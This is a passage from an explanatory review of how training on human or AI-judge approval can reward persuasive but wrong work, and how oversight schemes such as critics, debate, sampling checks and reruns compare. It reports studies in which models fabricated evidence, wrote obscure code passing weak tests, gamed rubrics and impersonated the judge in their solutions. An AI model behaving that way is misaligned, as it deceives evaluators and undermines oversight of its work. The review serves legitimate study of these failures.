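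The formula predicted human preferences correctly 68% of the time, about as often as the three AI judges Jahan and colleagues tested (68% to 69%). When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose the longer answer more often in these cases, by 248 to 184, and Llama 4 Scout's choices were closer to even. Small misspellings that left the text readable reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11%, while replacing words with synonyms reduced it by about 3%.

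A judge can agree with voters and still be wrong. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter task, in which the judge sees a reference answer checked by experts and decides which of two other answers contains more of its information, or declares a tie. The dataset has 1,618 questions from Reddit and Chinese exams, and 7,323 comparisons between answers of similar quality.

People and AI judges did this task with the same references and the same three options, so their scores can be compared.

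| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three people with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Counting words shared with the reference | 52.6% |
| Choosing by length alone | 47.7% |

The people had an advantage because other people had decided the correct verdicts, so an AI judge would lose a point for a reasonable but unusual choice. Even so, GPT-4o beat a simple count of shared words by only about five percentage points.

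The AI judges were especially poor at recognising ties. When people had rated the information in two answers as equally useful, the best AI judge also called a tie only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. If this carries over to reports, an AI judge comparing two equally sound reports will usually pick a winner, and small differences in presentation could decide which.

Fan and colleagues also found that the two AI judges they examined most often erred by failing to pick out the key points of an answer or by not penalising irrelevant and incorrect information. The second mistake is more worrying when reviewing a long report, because extra material can make the report seem more complete even when some of it is wrong.

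Newer models may do better. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, chose correctly 66.7% of the time on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels for objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, reached about 96%. The AI judges in the two long-answer datasets are mostly older models, so current ones would probably score higher. But a judge can often work through a mathematics or coding problem itself, and it can't do that with a staffing report if the staff lists are missing.

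## What training on reviewers' approval does to the cue

Developers use judgments of finished work both to evaluate language models and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and repeatedly adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. In some versions, an AI judge supplies the scores instead.

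Each training adjustment strengthens whatever earns approval, whether or not it makes the output more correct. If raters prefer coherent reports, the model will learn to write them, even when the central figure is wrong. Training on approval can therefore lead to the situation in the opening example, where nearly all reports read well and coherence is hardly evidence of correctness.

This training also makes models more useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, compares two models' responses to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model without the training named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, while the model with it gave the name and stopped. The textbook treats changes in style as the most compelling explanation of how RLHF works.

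*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three "rewards", or ways of scoring an output.

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the output is right, as experts with unlimited time would judge it |
| Human rating | Whether a person with limited time accepts the output |
| Training proxy | An automatic score that stands in for the human rating during training |

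Training directly raises the proxy's score. It raises human ratings only if the proxy predicts them well, and correctness only if people rate correct work higher than incorrect work. The proxy also learns raters' mistakes. For example, Hosking and colleagues' raters missed errors in assertive answers, and a reward model trained on such ratings will tend to favour assertive answers.

### The arithmetic of selection

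A simple model shows how much quality improves when a system selects its work for approval. Suppose that

approval = Q + K

where Q is the quality of a report and K is its persuasive part, meaning everything that wins approval without making the report better. Q and K are independent, and both follow normal curves. The system writes 16 reports and submits the one that would get the most approval.

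The highest of 16 draws from a normal curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of approval is √(var(Q) + var(K)), and on average a share var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(K)) of any extra approval reflects extra quality. Multiplying these gives

expected rise in Q = 1.77 × var(Q) / √(var(Q) + var(K))

The table shows two cases. It assumes that reviewers accept any report with more approval than the average report had before selection.

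| | K varies as much as Q | K has nine times the variance of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in quality, in standard deviations of Q | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Reports of below-average quality, before and after selection | 50%, then 6% | 50%, then 28% |
| Share of those reports that reviewers accept | 25%, then nearly all | 40%, then nearly all |
| Correlation between approval and quality | 0.71, then 0.48 | 0.32, then 0.18 |

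Quality improves in both cases, but much less when persuasiveness varies more. Reviewers also accept nearly all the poor reports that remain, because a poor report is selected only if it is unusually persuasive. The false positive rate can therefore rise sharply even as the work gets better, so a fair test of training has to measure correctness as well.

The model makes the strong assumption that Q and K are independent, so quality can't fall in it. If persuasive reports tend to be worse, perhaps because polishing takes effort away from checking, quality can fall. When K has nine times the variance of Q, quality falls if their correlation is below −1/3. If clear thinkers also write more persuasively, quality rises by more than the formula predicts. Training also differs from picking one of 16 finished reports, because it changes what the AI writes and can produce reports more persuasive than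 any of the original 16.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested an extreme case with real models. Wu trained reward models on human preferences after reversing some of the labels, then used them to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were reversed at random, they carried no information about quality. The reward model's scores for its chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates grew, but those answers were no better than randomly chosen ones. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39. Wu measured quality with another reward model, trained on the intact labels, so the result is evidence about information lost from the labels more than about whether the answers were true.

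Wu also found that raters' preferences may not be firm. In an experiment with 50 people, Wu sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they missed 91% of these swaps. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work, so this doesn't mean 91% of labels are wrong.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used small models from 2023, so their figures don't describe current systems.

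One model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder, wrote programs to solve problems that had an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model separately with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded the model when a program passed the two easiest tests. They did this to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

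Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They could consult the passage or run the program, but didn't know whether the model had produced the output before or after training. Three minutes isn't enough to read a whole passage, which would take more than ten at the pace Bowman and colleagues assume.

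| Training proxy | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues compared how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed problems can't explain the rise. Each comparison had about 100 such cases, so the uncertainty is roughly 13 percentage points either way.

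Most of the extra approval appears to have gone to wrong outputs. Accepting another right output lowers the error rate, and accepting another wrong one raises it by the same amount. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so if correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For questions, wrong answers received about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Training therefore made evaluators more willing to accept outputs and worse at telling right from wrong.

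Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people don't account for the increase. Evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

### What the wrong answers came to look like

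Before training, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for wrong answers. In one example, it began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently for the wrong answer and made subtler errors in reasoning about causes. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that incoherence became less useful as a warning, though Wen and colleagues give examples without counting how often this happened.

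The evidence in the arguments changed too. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one argument after training about who benefits from free access to research journals, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the wrong answer and cited the statistics as a reason. The model also quoted real fragments of the source that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking that the quotation was real didn't expose the mistake.

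After training, programs were harder to read. Incorrect programs had more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, which split a program into manageable parts. Evaluators had trouble following the logic, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The version written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

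Training on approval favours whatever passes reviewers' checks, so it doesn't always make work more fluent. For the questions, what passed was a persuasive argument, and for the programs, it was success on a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, using the answer key or the full set of tests, and had people judge 160 of the original 250 problems in each task. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate also rose much less than it had with the proxies. On the questions, this training did not reward good explanations, so the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "not sure". On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Reviewers who looked only at approval could therefore miss an improvement in a model's accuracy.

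### A critique of the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that faults in the training setup caused much of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong those incentives are in ordinary RLHF.

Their main objection is that the model could hardly learn to answer the questions correctly. The reward models scored each answer using the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They couldn't check the argument against its source, so they could reward only how convincing it sounded. The model in training was given just the first part of each passage, about 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. This left persuasion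 as the main way to score higher.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward. In roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in learning, but the decline in accuracy also seems to have depended on the older model or prompts.

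The programming task had milder faults. The training cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model.

In a reply published with a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model. They did this to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source, as in some earlier experiments on debate between models. They also say that they never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that cutting long inputs is common in training. But their paper presents the setup as standard practice and doesn't mention either restriction, so readers had good reason to think the results applied more widely.

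The critique substantially weakens the experiment as evidence about RLHF in general. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the wrong answers that remained in the corrected version (28%) were more or less persuasive than before. In the selection model above, accuracy and the false positive rate rise together.

The original setup is still relevant to reviewers who see only the finished work. A reward model without the passage is much like someone judging the staffing report without the council's staff lists. If developers train a system on such a reviewer's approval, they reward it for a plausible head count, whether or not the count is correct.

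### Newer tests with AI judges

Several studies from 2026 track models trained on scores from an AI judge with a rubric. They compare the training judge's scores with those of stronger judges not used in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judges' scores stall or fall, the model is probably reward hacking, which means raising its score without improving the work.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models from different developers checked whether the trained model deserved the credit it had just started to get on particular rubric items.

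With a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, the share of new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement or merely mentioned the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake less often.

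The rubric itself caused a further problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows how the trained model's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed when the panel judged without the rubric.

| Quality | Change after training |
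|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or faults to avoid. The model learned to write longer answers that made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues say they haven't proved that this imbalance caused the decline, but the decline would be a natural result of rewarding a report for covering every expected topic without checking its claims about them.

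In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence. On medical questions, the training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. They attribute this to criteria such as "well-organized" that recur across many prompts. A model can satisfy this criterion by opening every answer with a tidy list of points, whatever the list contains.

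The researchers tried leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when they left out about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points without this change.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may exploit useful cues especially early. It treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random error, much like Q + K. The researchers added their own bias by giving bonus points for an arbitrary feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

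On an instruction-following task, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the model began exploiting them at about step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until about step 478. This pattern comes from only six runs, but if it holds more widely, coherence would be particularly vulnerable to exploitation, because it often accompanies good work and training would therefore strengthen it from the start.

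Scores can also stop distinguishing between answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that AI judges can give high scores to responses that merely claim to be correct. At one late stage of training, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score couldn't rank them.

These studies used stronger judges than Wen and colleagues did, but the models they trained were still small. They also used AI judges as the standard of quality, and those judges may share some of the training judge's blind spots. None measured how often people accepted wrong answers.

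### Rating advice after seeing what it leads to

One possible remedy is to collect ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose hindsight feedback, in which evaluators rate advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens to someone who follows it. For example, a shopping assistant might falsely say that a television has 8K resolution. A customer may be pleased if asked to rate the conversation straight away, but will not be after learning what the television can do.

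Hindsight feedback separates rating advice from predicting its outcome. When people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. With hindsight feedback, a simulation supplies the outcome without using the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it is. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is imperfect.

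One version of a Llama 3 assistant was trained on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. A larger language model supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes. Then 200 people each used one of the two assistants to shop for a product with a required feature. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product had the feature. Buyers could then return the product.

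Liang and colleagues also calculated the true value of each decision. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
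| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so they couldn't be used to tell which assistant had served people better. People who were more satisfied at first tended to have made better decisions if they used the assistant trained on hindsight ratings, but there was no significant relationship for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. Training on immediate satisfaction seems to have removed much of its value as a cue, at least in this setting.

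Shopping suits the method unusually well because the simulation has each product's true features and the result is clear at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of consequences. In the staffing example, a simulation would have to predict, among other things, whether services could still run after the council removed 330 posts, and for that it would need the council's real staff and vacancy lists. If it took the head count from the report instead, it would repeat the double counting, and evaluators would again reward the wrong number.

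## Oversight schemes compared by what the reviewer has to check

Like hindsight feedback, other oversight schemes change what the reviewer has to judge. A reviewer can question the AI system about its report, read another system's objections, look up some of the claims or have a computer check the work. Catching a coherent but wrong report depends largely on comparing it with something its author didn't write.

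### Questioning the model

In the simplest scheme, the reviewer talks to the model. Bowman and colleagues tested this with a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks that a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts' answers are used only to score theirs.

Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed for each question. Participants could ask a chat model anything they liked.

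| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did clearly better than people or the model alone. But the results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues left out one person in each group who had beaten the model without help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out when to trust the model, which someone reviewing a new report can't do. When the participants' combined vote was at 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

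*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants sent fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Perhaps they answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They may also have asked more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

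A rough calculation shows that deferring could account for the whole gain. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. Suppose they defer to the model on the other 57%, and it is right 57.2% of the time. They then score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

which is almost exactly the observed 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. But a reviewer who works this way accepts every wrong answer on subjects they don't know.

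The story questions are better evidence for the scheme, because Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern there and participants couldn't have known the answers in advance. Many asked the model for quotations and then searched the story for them, so they could check the model against the text. Checking quotations has limits too, since the model that Wen and colleagues trained on approval learned to support wrong answers with real quotations.

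### When the reviewer knows the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The extended version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes the first experiment in full. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options, and the model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question the model freely, and half also read its arguments for both answers before they began.

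People who didn't read the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's answer every time. People who read both arguments scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. The arguments helped on the questions where the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. Those who hadn't read them deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

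The model's direct answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them (37.5%) still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during its conversation with the participant. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. So careful questioning exposed about one in five of the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is wrong but consistent.

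Their second experiment was closer to professional reviewing. They recruited 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's long answers to 48 questions and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. The model was again right 75% of the time. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, so after about 16 hours of research each, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer.

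Participants grew more confident in the model's answers after doing the research, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so the research helped them somewhat in telling right from wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the answer. How much that should reassure them depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. If research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never counts against a right one, finding nothing should raise the probability that an answer is right from 75% to 83%. If it exposes only 10%, the probability rises to 77%.

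For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, which made an informative search less likely. Someone checking the Wellington staffing review could likewise spend 20 minutes confirming the number of households and the average salary, and become more confident in a head count that included vacant posts twice.

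### Critiques that point to an error

A critic is a model used to find faults in a piece of work. The reviewer can then check whether a particular objection is right instead of searching forty pages for an error. If the objection is that the head count on page 12 includes posts that page 20 lists as vacant, the reviewer can check it in a few minutes.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of model-written code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that these critiques helped people find flaws, though critics sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. If both trends continue, it isn't obvious whether reviewers will gain or lose.

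Elasky and colleagues tested critics with AI judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, acting as judge, decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so it could in principle check everything.

In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without making it reject many more correct solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit.

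The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once the critic had commented. The judge took the critic's objection into account without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a second opinion can make a weak judge less careful.

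### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers over several rounds, and a judge who may know much less than they do picks the winner. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that debate is meant to reward each side for finding and explaining subtle flaws in the other's case, including ones the judge would have missed.

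Early experiments often used stories that only the debaters could read. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges in this setting. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so part of the benefit may come from debaters giving the judge missing evidence. That would still help a reviewer who lacks the council's staff lists, provided the debaters have the lists and can't misquote them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* reports that its training significantly improved judges' accuracy, which earlier attempts to train models for debate had not done.

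*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements, then chose again after seeing arguments. Some saw a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, others heard from a single adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

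| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the starting score was below chance. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. If those group sizes are right, the 95% interval for the final debate score runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance.

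*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a clearer difference when people judged claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single adviser. Some people who stayed wrong also became more confident after hearing the single adviser.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a debate, members of a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than members of a wrong minority adopted the right one, but the pattern reversed in more varied panels.

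These comparisons probably make debate look better than it is, because an adviser that has to defend false statements is easy to improve on. A system that writes a report normally defends the answer it thinks is right. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which an oversight scheme with human judges beat a leading model that chose its own answer. They ran this harder test in two experiments, and neither scheme beat the model, although they didn't test a debate with several rounds.

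### Training against a critic

Debate can also be used to set rewards in training, with the judge seeing an opponent's objections before deciding what to reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained directly on it.

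| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who saw the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed almost half of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. With further training, accuracy declined when the judge saw only the solution, but it held up with a critic. This matters when there is no answer key, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

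Training without a critic shows that writing can be persuasive even when the work is unsound. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also used authoritative language and sometimes called the problem faulty. With a critic, it no longer impersonated the judge, but it still skipped steps and occasionally called the problem faulty.

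But the critic also learned to persuade. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which left little room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

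Training can make a critic's objections less informative as a cue, just as it does with coherence. Suppose 30% of reports are wrong, and an honest critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an error, so it raises the probability that a report is wrong from 30% to 63%, even if the reviewer can't assess the objection. If the critic objects to every report, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%. Kenton and colleagues' critic moved in this direction. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The judge then had to assess the content of each objection, because the fact that the critic had objected was little evidence of an error.

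A critic may also be right and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make solutions easier to check by requiring short numbered steps. The model's accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster than with ordinary solutions. So the orderly layout, which might make an argument easier for a human to follow, didn't help this judge.

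Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar benefit from critics without training a model. It sampled many answers to each of 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions and selected those that a weak judge preferred. On the programming and proof questions, the selected answers became less accurate as selection for the judge's preference grew stronger. Adding a critic countered this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, though a test this small could easily miss a modest effect.

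### Whether debate adds a check or a second persuasive text

When reviewers can't check either side's claims, debate gives them two persuasive texts instead of one. This may make them doubt correct work as well as incorrect work, as two-sided explanations can do with lay readers.

A debate helps the judge more when it leads to a fact the judge can check. Elasky and colleagues' best critics gave the judge an input on which the program failed, or an example that the puzzle solution didn't fit. The judge could check it without deciding which side sounded more convincing. In the staffing case, a critic might ask whether the head count includes vacant posts. The question is useful if the reviewer can then get the vacancy list. Otherwise, the original system can reply that it excluded vacant posts, and the reviewer must choose which side to believe.

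Some errors may never come up. Two copies of one model can share a mistaken belief, and neither can mention last year's library merger if neither has a record of it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also raises the possibility that both sides' best arguments become too complex for the judge to follow. Nearly all the evidence comes from short answers. A critic might miss errors in forty pages that it would catch in a paragraph, as the tests of AI reviewers on whole papers suggest.

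### Checking some of the claims

A reviewer can also compare a sample of a report's claims with their sources. Random samples catch common errors much more reliably than rare ones.

If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that 30 random checks find at least one error is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

If one of a report's 200 claims is wrong, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has only a 15% chance of checking that one. If the wrong claim is the head count that the report's main finding depends on, the main finding is wrong too, and the reviewer will most likely find no errors in the sample.

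The reviewer could instead check the claims that the conclusion depends on. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and its conclusion depends on 30 of them. The table shows the chance of finding at least one error under each approach if every check is reliable.

| Errors in the report | 30 random claims | 30 claims chosen as carrying the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, scattered at random | 81% | 81% |
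| One that undermines the conclusion, and the reviewer chose the right 30 | 15% | 100% |
| One that undermines the conclusion, and the reviewer chose only 20 of the right 30 | 15% | 67% |

Choosing well what to check matters most when the errors are few and serious. The reviewer can choose by working backwards from the recommendation. In the staffing review, the saving depends on the number of surplus posts, which depends on the head count and on how many employees the council is supposed to need. A few steps like this lead to the staff list, where the double counting would be visible.

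The report itself can influence which claims the reviewer chooses to check. A summary draws attention to its headline figures rather than the assumptions behind them. Asking the author for a list of key claims has the same weakness, because a system that doesn't recognise the vacancy count as a problem won't list it. A reviewer who samples claims from the report also can't select one that the report leaves out.

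Random checks are better for estimating how common errors are, because neither the author nor the reviewer influences which claims they cover. But a report with 17 wrong claims among 200 would still pass 30 random checks about 6% of the time, so a clean sample proves less than it seems to. Random checks also prevent an AI system in training from learning which claims are safe to get wrong. A reviewer with time for 30 checks could spend most of them on claims that the conclusion depends on and keep a few for claims chosen at random.

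Software can do some of this checking. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested an auditing system that requires a report to name the file behind each number and then checks that the number appears there. The check flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with their results file or run log. It flagged none of 25 results that were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the run log. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them.

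The 25 cases are coherent but wrong in the strictest sense, because the report and its supporting files agree on a false result. The automatic check compares one part of the record with another, so it can't catch them. The AI auditor could, but it also made mistakes, including false alarms. In Dong's test on scientific code, it flagged 36% of correct programs at least once over eight readings, even with a clearer description of the task. Access to logs and code therefore helps most when a reviewer checks whether the work behind the numbers is right.

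### Rerunning the code

Dong reran the code to establish which of these results were right. This kind of check doesn't depend on the prose. If a paper reports 91% accuracy and its code gives 84%, no explanation in the text can make the two agree. Rerunning can expose an invented experiment or a number that someone changed after the run.

Rerunning the code can't show that it answers the right question. If the test data influenced the training, a second run will produce the same inflated score. A spreadsheet that adds vacant posts to a staff list already containing them will return the same wrong head count every time. The reviewer no longer has to judge whether the author copied the result honestly, but still has to judge the data and the method.

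Tests with known answers go further because they check the code against something outside it, but a reviewer also has to check the tests. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the evaluators' own tests were too simple to expose many of the wrong programs. Dong used tests written by scientists and cites an expert audit of them, which found contradictory instructions and tolerances so narrow that correct solutions failed.

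### Formal proof

Mathematics allows the most complete check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. A proof with a gap won't compile, even if the argument flows so well that a human reader might miss the gap.

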